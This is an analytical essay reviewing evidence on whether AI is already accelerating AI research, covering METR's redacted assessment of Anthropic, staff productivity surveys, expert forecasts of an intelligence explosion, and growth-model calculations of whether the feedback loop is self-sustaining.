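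Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research, with AI as a plausible cause, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, thinks the company has already met it and infers a far larger speedup for individual researchers.

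### Who controlled the evidence

Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. The redacted material includes key intermediate measurements and estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR listed these subjects in a table so that readers would know what kind of evidence was missing.

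Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is believable, because a description of what makes Anthropic's research faster would be useful to its competitors. Brinsa quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Whatever the motive, the redactions prevent readers from working out for themselves why METR chose 80% instead of, say, 40%. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers might still have been unsure of the right figure after seeing it.

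Anthropic also cancelled one planned check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR had intended to examine how the company divided its computing power between improving its models' capabilities and safety work. Such a check might have helped outsiders judge how much experimental compute had grown, which Tadepalli had to guess.

Anthropic could benefit from reporting either faster or slower progress, so readers can't simply adjust its figures downward. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company invited METR to look at its data while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Rapid progress attracts investors and new employees. The business school professor Ethan Mollick, quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, found "some marketing" in Anthropic's essay along with "a lot of very sincere beliefs".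 But a figure just below two keeps the company under a threshold in its own safety policy, and evidence of runaway progress could bring regulation.

METR is more independent than Anthropic but not fully disinterested. It is funded by donations and took no payment for the assessment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member discussed a job with Anthropic during this period and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also depends on AI companies for access, and notes that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. Its work is also part of the AI risk literature, even when its methods come from elsewhere.

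Someone with legal powers could check more. Mowshowitz endorses a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress should subpoena Anthropic.

### Why METR's result still carries weight

METR decided on its own methods and conclusions, and it has publicly criticised Anthropic before. In May 2026, six months before the assessment, it published a review that found Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026). Among other problems, METR thought the company's staff survey was too small and too badly framed to provide much evidence about the level of risk. METR probably would not have published this review if it wanted only to keep Anthropic happy.

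METR's 2025 trial found that AI slowed experienced developers down, and Mowshowitz writes that the team had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic. Greenblatt, who is also worried about AI risk, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. People who change their minds because of confidential evidence can still be wrong, but their conclusion is better evidence than one that merely confirms what they already believed. METR also published the analyses that gave 1.1 and 1.4, which weaken its headline result.

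Public data offer a partial check. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of AI capability, including its own version of the ECI and METR's time horizon, and found clear acceleration in several. The acceleration appeared around 2024, when companies released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

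That finding makes it more plausible that capabilities can accelerate, but it also makes the cause of an acceleration harder to identify. The arrival of reasoning models, a new method, coincided with faster progress before AI agents were doing much of the research. Another new method could have helped Anthropic in late 2025, when METR thinks factors other than AI played a large part. METR thinks AI has since become the main cause, but its reasons for thinking so are among the evidence Anthropic redacted.

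## Surveys of AI users and forecasts by experts

Because much of the evidence at Anthropic is redacted, surveys of AI users offer another way to estimate how much AI speeds up research. Other surveys ask AI researchers whether they expect an intelligence explosion. Users can at least draw on experience when they estimate their own productivity, whereas nobody has seen an intelligence explosion.

### Reported gains in productivity

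Reported gains rose quickly between 2025 and spring 2026, though the surveys did not all measure the same thing.

| Respondents | What they estimated | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic engineers and researchers, 2025 | Productivity | 1.5 times |
| 16 Anthropic staff, on Claude Opus 4.6 | Productivity | 2.5 times (mean) |
| 130 Anthropic staff, on Claude Mythos Preview | Productivity compared with no AI | about 4 times (geometric mean) |
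| 349 technical workers, February to April 2026 | Value of their work | 1.4 to 2 times (medians) |
| The same 349 workers | Speed at their tasks | 3 times (median) |

The first three rows come from Anthropic surveys. Individual answers about Opus 4.6 ranged from 1.3 to 8 times. A geometric mean is never higher than an ordinary mean, so the rise from 2.5 to 4 would be at least as large if Anthropic had used ordinary means for both models.

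The last two rows come from METR, which asked about value in three ways. It asked how many months respondents would have needed to produce equally valuable work without AI, and how many copies of them, all without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. It also asked for a fraction of the value, which should have been the reciprocal of the answer in months. It wasn't, so at least some respondents did not have a clear idea of the quantity.

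AI can speed up work much more than it raises the work's value. In an example from METR, a researcher spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. In a 40-hour week, the same work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours without AI, a speedup of 3.9, even though the other 36 hours of work went no faster. If the website hardly matters to the project, AI has barely raised the value of the week's work.

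METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public results from only two, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew that developers in its 2025 trial had believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and METR paid about 70% of the participants. People enthusiastic about AI may have been more willing to answer.

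### What a fourfold gain would mean

The figure of about four comes from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report that accompanied the model. METR describes the survey behind it as a poll on the workplace messaging service Slack. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026), the AI safety group Redwood Research complained that Anthropic had said almost nothing about how it carried out the survey.

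A fourfold gain could mean that AI helps staff as much as working four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. It could also mean that AI is worth as much as quadrupling the staff, or only that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without it. Working four times as fast is worth more than having four times as many people, because more people have to divide up the work and coordinate. The claim about last week's tasks is the weakest, because people with AI take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

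Redwood Research's own rough guess was that the gain was equivalent to working about 1.55 times as fast at everything. Redwood assumes that two thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and one third from larger training runs, and that research speed depends on labour and compute as in Greenblatt's formula. Under these assumptions, a fourfold gain would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast, and a 1.55-fold gain would make it about 1.2 times as fast.

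Anthropic also put the overall effect below two, but estimated that reaching two would require a staff uplift roughly ten times as large, or about 40. With Redwood Research's assumptions, an uplift of a little over five would be enough. To get 40, the exponent on labour in the formula would have to be about 0.25 instead of 0.55. So even a perfect survey of productivity wouldn't settle how much researchers' labour matters to AI progress.

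Anthropic reported some evidence that staff impressions can be inaccurate. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, employees claimed several times that it had made a major research contribution by itself. When the company followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than claimed or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

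In a separate survey, Anthropic asked 18 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One thought it already could, and four thought it had a 50% chance of being able to after three months' work on its harness. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as the numbers for the previous model had.

Anthropic had relied on a similar survey in its February 2026 risk report. Most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy, so its judgement that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do an entry-level researcher's job rested mainly on the answers of 16 employees, according to METR. In its May review, METR criticised the survey's size, framing and coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one, which matters when each person makes up 6% of the sample. METR still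 agreed that the risk was very low, but its reasons included its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research.

METR recommends larger surveys with more precise questions, and suggests asking managers and productivity researchers as well as the people doing the work. Managers might be better at judging whether extra output was valuable, though they may also want to justify their spending on AI.

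### Asking machine-learning authors about the argument

The largest surveys on the intelligence explosion come from AI Impacts, an organisation in Berkeley that collects evidence about the future of AI. Thorstad lists it among the institutes whose work on existential risk has been influenced by the singularity hypothesis. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey, conducted in autumn 2023, of 2,778 people who had published at six leading venues. The response rate was 15%, and about 300 of the respondents were asked about an intelligence explosion.

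Respondents read an argument, attributed to "some people", that once AI does almost all research and development, better AI will make technology advance faster, and AI itself along with it. In less than five years, this process "could cause technological progress to become more than an order of magnitude faster". Respondents then answered the question: "How likely do you find this argument to be broadly correct?"

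The median answer was in the 41–60% band, as in 2016 and 2022. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in the 2016 survey, 29% of respondents thought the argument likely or quite likely to be correct, 21% gave it about even odds, and 50% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely.

The word "could" makes the argument easy to accept, since someone who gives a tenfold acceleration a one-in-five chance can consistently call it correct. Respondents were more cautious when asked how likely explosive progress would be after machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their median probability was 20% two years after that point and 80% 30 years after it. Grace and colleagues conclude that the typical respondent did not expect a rapid acceleration but took the possibility seriously.

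Between 2022 and 2023, the same surveys' forecast of when machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys, and it seems to have changed researchers' minds about how soon machines would match people, but not about what would happen afterwards. The three identical medians could mean that researchers' views on the aftermath are settled, but the answer bands are wide enough to hide a modest shift.

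Small changes in wording also made a large difference. When Grace and colleagues asked about automating every *occupation* instead of every *task*, the forecast date moved from 2047 to 2116. We can't use opinions this sensitive to phrasing to determine whether the chance of an intelligence explosion is 20% or 50%.

The survey also asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade with half as much of each input. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress most, and that halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it least. If they are right, adding AI researchers without adding chips may help less than the simplest growth models imply. But suspiciously many respondents answered 0% or 100%, and Grace and colleagues think some misunderstood the question.

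### Interviews and the split between companies and universities

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea of recursive self-improvement, but 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. The most commonly mentioned constraint was computing power.

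The figure of 20 out of 25 is weak evidence about AI researchers in general. 157 of the 182 people invited did not take part. Field and colleagues found seven of the participants by searching for papers with terms such as "intelligence explosion", and ten through recommendations and professional contacts, including contacts from a training programme in AI alignment.

Researchers at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers said they had repeatedly seen sceptical predictions fail. Academics pointed to decades of unfulfilled promises in AI, and one said that raising such ideas could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". The split could come from better information inside the companies, from the fact that people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join them,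 or from both.

In 15 interviews, both optimists and sceptics distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas for it, and they often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. The shadow evaluations of 2026 later supported this expectation, as agents handled the engineering well but chose poor approaches.

### Why new data may not settle the disagreement

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) brought together researchers, forecasters and policy experts for a day and a half in July 2025. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports that participants often talked past each other because they had different ideas of how automation works.

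They describe four such pictures. In one, AI does a growing share of research and the improvements compound into an explosion. In another, AI's share also grows, but each improvement yields too little, so capabilities level off. In the other two, people keep a lasting role, either because some tasks are hard to automate or because progress keeps creating new tasks that AI cannot yet do.

Each side could also explain away evidence for the other's view. In 2025, models were poor at using a mouse and keyboard. Participants who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress could attribute it to the software that connected the model to the computer. A rising share of automated tasks could mean that AI will soon automate the rest, or that it has only automated the easy ones. Toner and colleagues conclude that an intelligence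 explosion may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out.

That seems too pessimistic about some kinds of data. AI's share of the work would rise in both an explosion and a levelling off, so it can't distinguish them, but the rate of progress for a given amount of computing power would. Toner and colleagues themselves suggest tracking how companies divide their research spending, and whether their researchers have to keep taking on new kinds of work that AI can't do. Companies already have this information, and could publish it without waiting for agreement on what it means.

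### Forecasts of a threefold acceleration

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out which observations would change forecasters' minds. They surveyed eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. They asked whether AI would advance as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

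The unit was effective compute, which combines growth in computing power with gains from better algorithms. If effective compute had grown tenfold a year, for example, it would have grown a millionfold in six years. Growing that much in two years would take a thousandfold increase each year.

The median probability was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. Both groups thought a big acceleration in physical computing power was unlikely, so they were mostly forecasting faster progress in software. When METR asked them to suppose that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians became 20.5% and 18%. This removed most of the gap between the groups, which is more encouraging than CSET's conclusion. But the groups disagreed more when METR asked them to suppose that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers. The expert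 forecasters then thought a threefold acceleration was more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

With so few participants, replacing one or two could have changed the medians noticeably, and METR calls the results only suggestive. Only one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science. METR later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast by October 2026, which is below the threefold threshold and based on a different measure of progress.

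### How forecasters have done so far

Forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts came closer but still expected too little, and company leaders expected slightly too much. Superforecasters had predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd put it at $100 billion by July. Todd himself, who was more optimistic about AI than most, had predicted a score of 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of the year, but models had reached 94% by September.

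The machine-learning authors also underestimated how fast AI would progress. In 2023 their combined forecast was that AI would need 27 years to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. About three years later, AI systems proved VP ≠ VNP, which had been open since the 1970s. However, Epoch AI found that median forecasts for AI benchmarks in 2025 were mostly close, with one clear underestimate.

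This record is a reason to expect AI to reach research milestones sooner than forecasters say, but a much weaker reason to expect an explosion once it does. In METR's pilot study, superforecasters gave a threefold acceleration an 18% chance, and experts gave it 20.5%, if AI outperforms people on month-long research projects. Those estimates would still apply if the superforecasters were wrong only about how soon that will happen. The estimates could also be too low, but Todd's results don't test them, because benchmark scores and revenue can beat expectations when companies spend more on chips, even if AI does none of the research.

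### Agreement among people who have read the same texts

By September 2026, some prominent AI researchers considered an intelligence explosion possible. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could compress years of AI progress into months or less. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They call the evidence preliminary, mixed and in some cases indirect, and say they lack direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow the process.

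Eric Horvitz of Microsoft co-wrote the paper. Thorstad quotes a 2012 report by Horvitz and Bart Selman on a panel that regretted "a tendency … to dwell on radical long-term outcomes of AI research". Someone associated with that complaint signing such a paper means more than a long-standing believer in an intelligence explosion doing so. But the panel objected to how much attention these outcomes received, and a person could hold that view in 2012 and still think an explosion possible.

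Many of these opinions are not independent of the AI risk literature. Grace and colleagues gave respondents a modern version of Good's argument. Field and colleagues took their term for AI that automates research from Daniel Eth, and Toner and colleagues introduce the subject with the work of Good and Tom Davidson. Eth and Davidson both co-wrote the Chan paper, which relies on Davidson's modelling to address the problem of hard-to-automate tasks. An earlier survey, Bostrom and Müller's *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, had an even closer connection. The leading AI researchers invited to take part were told that Bostrom would use the results in *Superintelligence*.

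Shared sources greatly reduce what a large sample can add. If the errors of any two respondents have a correlation of ρ, the average of *n* answers is only as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between respondents' errors (ρ) is 0.3, 300 respondents provide about as much information as 3.3 independent ones, and 25 provide about as much as three. Nobody has measured ρ for these surveys, but at any value well above zero, asking more people with the same background soon adds little information.

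Agreement among experts is still some evidence. If complexity theory or the no-free-lunch theorems plainly ruled out recursive self-improvement, more than two of Field's 25 interviewees would probably have dismissed it. Experts can also provide useful evidence about their own work, such as which parts of a project still need a person. But few of them have measured the returns to AI research, so when they agree about those returns, they are mostly repeating the published estimates.

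## What the measurements imply when put into the growth condition

Growth theory gives a condition for self-sustaining acceleration but not the values needed to check whether it is met. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues put published estimates into the condition and concluded that AI was not yet speeding up AI research enough to meet it. Two months later, Cotra inferred from METR's assessment that AI was probably making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast. Both findings could be true, although they appear to conflict.

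### The September calculation

Cunningham and colleagues write the condition as three numbers that have to multiply to more than 1:

returns to research × gain in research effort from capability × gain in capability from efficiency > 1

The product can be called the loop strength. They use 1 for the returns to research (*r*) because they assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both tripled each year. They use 6.5 for the last number, which is the slope of models' ECI scores against the natural logarithm of training compute. At that slope, doubling efficiency or training compute adds about 4.5 ECI points.

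They had almost no direct evidence for the middle number, so they calculated how large it would have to be and found that each ECI point would have to raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%. One more point takes about 15% more efficiency, and with *r* at 1, efficiency keeps growing at the same rate only if research effort also rises by 15%. Each point therefore has to add the extra effort needed for the next. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have had to raise Anthropic's research effort by 15%.

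To see whether gains have been that large, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear uplift at the start of that period, and use the fourfold uplift from Anthropic's staff survey for the end. Spread evenly over 16 points, that is (ln 4)/16 ≈ 0.087, or about 9% per point. The loop strength is then 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56. For it to reach 1, the uplift over those 16 points would have had to be nearly twelvefold.

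The inputs come mostly from Epoch AI and Anthropic. In a note for METR, where the lead author works, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

### How easily the answer changes

The next table changes one or two inputs at a time. The gains per point are continuously compounded.

| Assumption | Gain in research effort per ECI point | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 8.7% | 0.56 |
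| Efficiency grows sixfold a year (*r* = 1.6) | 8.7% | 0.92 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year (*r* = 2.1) | 8.7% | 1.18 |
| Researchers' labour has an exponent of 0.55 in research effort | 4.8% | 0.31 |
| The uplift was 1.55 instead of 4 | 2.7% | 0.18 |
| Labour exponent of 0.55 and tenfold efficiency growth | 4.8% | 0.65 |

With the other values fixed, an *r* of about 1.8 would reverse the conclusion. That would require efficiency to grow sevenfold a year, or research effort to grow only 1.9-fold. Either is possible. Forethought's *Will AI R and D automation cause a software intelligence explosion*, by Eth and Davidson, finds that efficiency has probably grown faster than research effort, although it measures effort by the number of human researchers. The tenfold estimate comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which says that relaxing some statistical assumptions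 could change some estimates by close to a factor of ten. It also says that most of the progress may be due to better data.

The inputs also have to be consistent with one another, which limits how far anyone can raise *r* in this way. At 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold rise, 16 points correspond to about an 11.7-fold rise in efficiency and training compute combined. If efficiency had grown tenfold a year, algorithms alone would have produced that rise in just under 13 months. Opus 4.8 came out later than that, and the calculation leaves no room for any gain from larger training runs. Slower growth in research effort is therefore a more plausible route to an *r* of 1.8, at least for Claude.

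The fourfold uplift is the weakest input. It is a self-report about people's output, whereas research effort also includes experimental compute. Applying the labour exponent from Greenblatt's formula lowers the loop strength to 0.31. Redwood Research also doubted that the uplift was anywhere near four. The survey asked about Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview scores higher, the gain per point was smaller.

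An average over 16 points can also hide changes within that range. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The figure in Anthropic's surveys rose from 2.5 for Opus 4.6 to about 4 for Mythos Preview. If those two models are fewer than three ECI points apart, the loop was above the threshold between them, provided the self-reports are accurate and represent research effort as a whole.

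A recent jump in research effort would make the estimate of *r* too low. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running models for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues left this increase out because the share was probably still small and because their estimate of efficiency growth dates from 2024.

### A check that does not use staff surveys

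The same paper suggests another way to estimate the middle number. Suppose one more ECI point is worth as much as running a certain percentage more copies of an AI researcher. The gain in research effort is then that percentage times the share of research spending used to run AI researchers. An older Epoch AI study implies that the percentage is between 15 and 30.

At 30%, the company would have to spend more than half of its research budget on running AI to reach the threshold. At 15%, even the whole budget would fall just short. No AI company publishes this share, but OpenAI's hundredfold increase means the equivalent share of its research compute was at most 1% at the start of 2026. By this method, the loop was almost certainly weak until recently. The method assumes that companies divide their budgets efficiently, and the 15–30% range comes from models that are now several generations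 old, so the result is no more reliable than the survey. But it doesn't depend on anyone's impression of their own productivity.

The figure of 6.5 is better measured, although it assumes that better algorithms can always substitute for larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which they cannot:

capability = (the smaller of efficiency and training compute) × training compute

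If training compute stays at 100 and efficiency rises from 10 to 100, capability rises from 1,000 to 10,000. After that, better algorithms add nothing until the company gets more chips. The economists also point out that researchers may have found methods suited to large training runs because companies kept making their runs larger. An AI told to improve itself with a fixed number of chips might look for different methods.

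### What the calculation leaves out

The September sum covers only the loop in which better algorithms produce better researchers. It leaves out the economic loop through revenue and investment, and the loop in which using chips more efficiently lets a company run more AI researchers. The sum of 0.56 could therefore be too low for the whole system.

Accelerating AI revenue does not necessarily show that the economic loop is gaining strength, because combined revenue can accelerate even when each company grows at a constant rate. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and Anthropic's share of the total was rising. If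 one company starts with revenue of 4 and grows 3.5-fold a year while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.8-fold in the first year, 6.2-fold in the second and 7.9-fold in the third.

### How Cotra gets to tenfold

Cotra takes METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before and infers how much faster the researchers must be.

| Step | Result | Basis |
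|---|---|---|
| Capabilities improve faster | About 2 times | Estimated from benchmark scores, with a wide range |
| AI is the main cause | Accepted | METR's judgement, with its reasons redacted |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows faster | 2.5 to 3 times, widened to 2 to 3 | Assumption about how much algorithms contribute |
| Researchers needed this uplift at the start | 4 to 9 times | Assumption that labour and experimental compute matter equally |
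| Researchers need this uplift now | About 10 times | Guess that allows for ideas getting harder to find |

The third step assumes that training compute keeps growing at its old rate, so all of the acceleration has to come from algorithms. To double overall progress, algorithmic efficiency has to grow 2.5 times as fast if algorithms used to supply two thirds of progress, and three times as fast if they supplied half. The fourth step squares that multiple, because in Cotra's simple model quadrupling labour with the same experimental compute only doubles the rate of discovery. The last step accounts for easy ideas running out sooner when progress is faster, which means the uplift has to keep rising just to maintain the new pace.

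Only the first step is a measurement, and squaring it magnifies its uncertainty. Before adjusting for ideas getting harder to find, the low end of METR's range, 1.3, implies an uplift of 2.1 to 2.6, while the high end, 3, implies 16 to 25.

The squaring also assumes that experimental compute did not speed up along with labour. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had strong reason to increase it in proportion. In that case no squaring is needed, and an uplift of 2.5 to 3 would have been enough at the start. Kwa (2026) estimates that a doubling needs an uplift of only about 3.5, but he means doubling the speed of research rather than the growth of capabilities. His estimate therefore leaves out training compute, and it makes no allowance for ideas getting harder to find.

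Cotra cites informal reports from Anthropic staff of an uplift of about 12 as support for her estimate. I give these reports little weight. Her range is wide enough to fit many different reports, and Anthropic's staff have previously overstated how much AI helped them. She also means everyone doing everything ten times as fast, and it is not clear that the staff who said 12 meant that kind of uplift.

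### Why a doubling need not sustain itself

Cotra's estimate of the uplift, even if correct, describes how much AI helps now, while the September condition depends on how much more the next model will help. If AI makes researchers ten times as fast, and we use their speed as a measure of total research effort, one more ECI point would have to make them about 11.7 times as fast to meet the 15% threshold.

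A loop below the threshold can still raise the pace of progress a great deal while outside inputs keep growing. Take the published loop strength of 0.56. Each 1% of progress that comes from more staff and chips leads to another 0.56% through AI's help with research, which leads to another 0.31%, and so on. The total approaches a limit:

1% / (1 − 0.56) = about 2.3%

Progress would therefore settle at about 2.3 times the pace it would have had without feedback, rather than keep accelerating. A loop strength of 0.5 is enough to double the pace permanently. So METR's result is close to what would be expected from a loop that Cunningham and colleagues consider too weak to sustain itself.

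This does not show that the loop is weak, because progress with a loop strength above 1 would also pass through twice its old pace as it sped up. A single measurement can't distinguish that case from a loop strength below 1, but the two would diverge if the outside inputs stopped growing. Suppose that λ and *r* are both 1, and that Anthropic froze its staff and chips just after the growth rate of efficiency had doubled from a tripling each year. With a loop strength of 0.56, growth would fall back to its old rate after about a year, by which time efficiency would have risen nearly fivefold. With a loop strength above 1, growth would keep speeding up.

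Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The September calculation is meant to determine whether it does compound, and a tenfold uplift is not enough to tell.

### The same sum with newer figures

With the reported uplift of 12 and 16 points as before, the September calculation gives a loop strength of 1.01. That figure is too high, because the staff were describing internal models newer than Opus 4.8, so the gain has to be spread over more points. The loop strength is 0.81 with 20 points and 0.67 with 24, both below the threshold. Also accounting for experimental compute, using Greenblatt's exponent, would lower these to 0.44 and 0.37.

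The loop looks stronger in the most recent period. If uplift rose from 4 to 12 between the spring and autumn of 2026, the loop was above the threshold of 1, provided the models gained no more than seven points. If they gained ten, its strength was only about 0.7. But this estimate compares a survey with informal remarks, and people may have been answering different questions. The newer figures are consistent with a loop that is getting stronger, as Cunningham and colleagues expected, but they are too unreliable to show whether it has crossed the threshold.

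### How large an acceleration could be

The calculations so far describe a company where people still do much of the research. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden model what might happen after full automation. They assume that when a company first deploys AI that can do all of its research, software progress jumps to between 2 and 32 times its 2020 to 2024 pace, with a median of 8. These values are informed guesses, based partly on surveys of AI researchers and partly on lists of things such an AI could do, and they come from an organisation that takes rapid acceleration seriously.

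Progress after the jump depends on *r*. The next table applies Jones's equation to their range for *r*, with λ set to 1 and research effort rising in step with efficiency. It shows how many years of progress at the old pace would occur in the first year.

| Initial speed-up | r = 0.8 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.6 years | 2 years |
| 8 times | 4.2 years | 8 years |
| 32 times | 8.3 years | 32 years |

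With *r* at 0.8, the acceleration fades, yet the median case still fits more than four years of progress into one. The size of the initial speedup therefore matters a great deal even when *r* is below 1, and the September calculation leaves it out. With *r* at 1.2 and an eightfold initial speedup, the equation has efficiency reaching infinity in about eight months, if efficiency was tripling each year beforehand. In practice, training times or some limit on software would intervene first.

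### Looking for amplification from one model to the next

Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences takes a different approach in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. He borrows from the mathematics of systems with delays and asks what happens to a small extra improvement. If it leads to a larger one in the next development cycle, the process amplifies itself. His test is a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections:

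reproduction number = *χa* / *σ*

Let *a* be how much a gain in AI capability could raise later research productivity, *χ* the fraction of that benefit that survives review, testing and deployment, and *σ* how quickly research gets harder. Suppose *a* is 0.3, *χ* is 0.5 and *σ* is 0.2. Then *aχ/σ* is 0.75, which is below the threshold of 1, so extra gains die away. If the company removes a bottleneck such as human code review and *χ* rises to 0.8, the ratio rises to 1.2 and the process crosses the threshold, even though the model hasn't improved.

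In this model, the speed of progress is poor evidence of whether the reproduction number is above 1. More staff and chips speed up development without changing that number, and a process just above 1 can look ordinary for a long time. The delay between models also limits how fast the process can grow. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a six-month cycle, the effect of an extra improvement takes at least 1.9 years to double, however many researchers the company has.

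Burtsev's model also covers companies that learn from one another. If two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7, and each passes on gains worth 0.4 to the other, the pair has a reproduction number of 1.1. A calculation for Anthropic alone would leave out these shared gains. Burtsev gives no estimate for any real company and describes his simulations as demonstrations rather than forecasts.

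### Data that would separate the two cases

A company could measure the middle number directly by randomly assigning research teams either its newest model or the previous one, giving every team the same experimental compute, and comparing their progress. If the models were one ECI point apart and *r* was 1, a 15% difference in progress would be at the threshold. The experiment would have to be large to detect that difference, and the teams would have to work long enough for their results to matter.

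Companies could also report the pace of progress alongside the growth of their staff, training compute and experimental compute. If those inputs keep growing steadily and the pace stays near double the old rate, the loop is probably below 1. If the pace instead climbs to three and then four times the old rate, the loop is probably above 1, or getting there. Pace figures reported without the inputs could easily mislead. Kwa calculates that if research compute grew eightfold in two years while AI made researchers 3.5 times as fast, research would go about five times as fast. AI's help would account for only a doubling, and the rest would come from the added compute.
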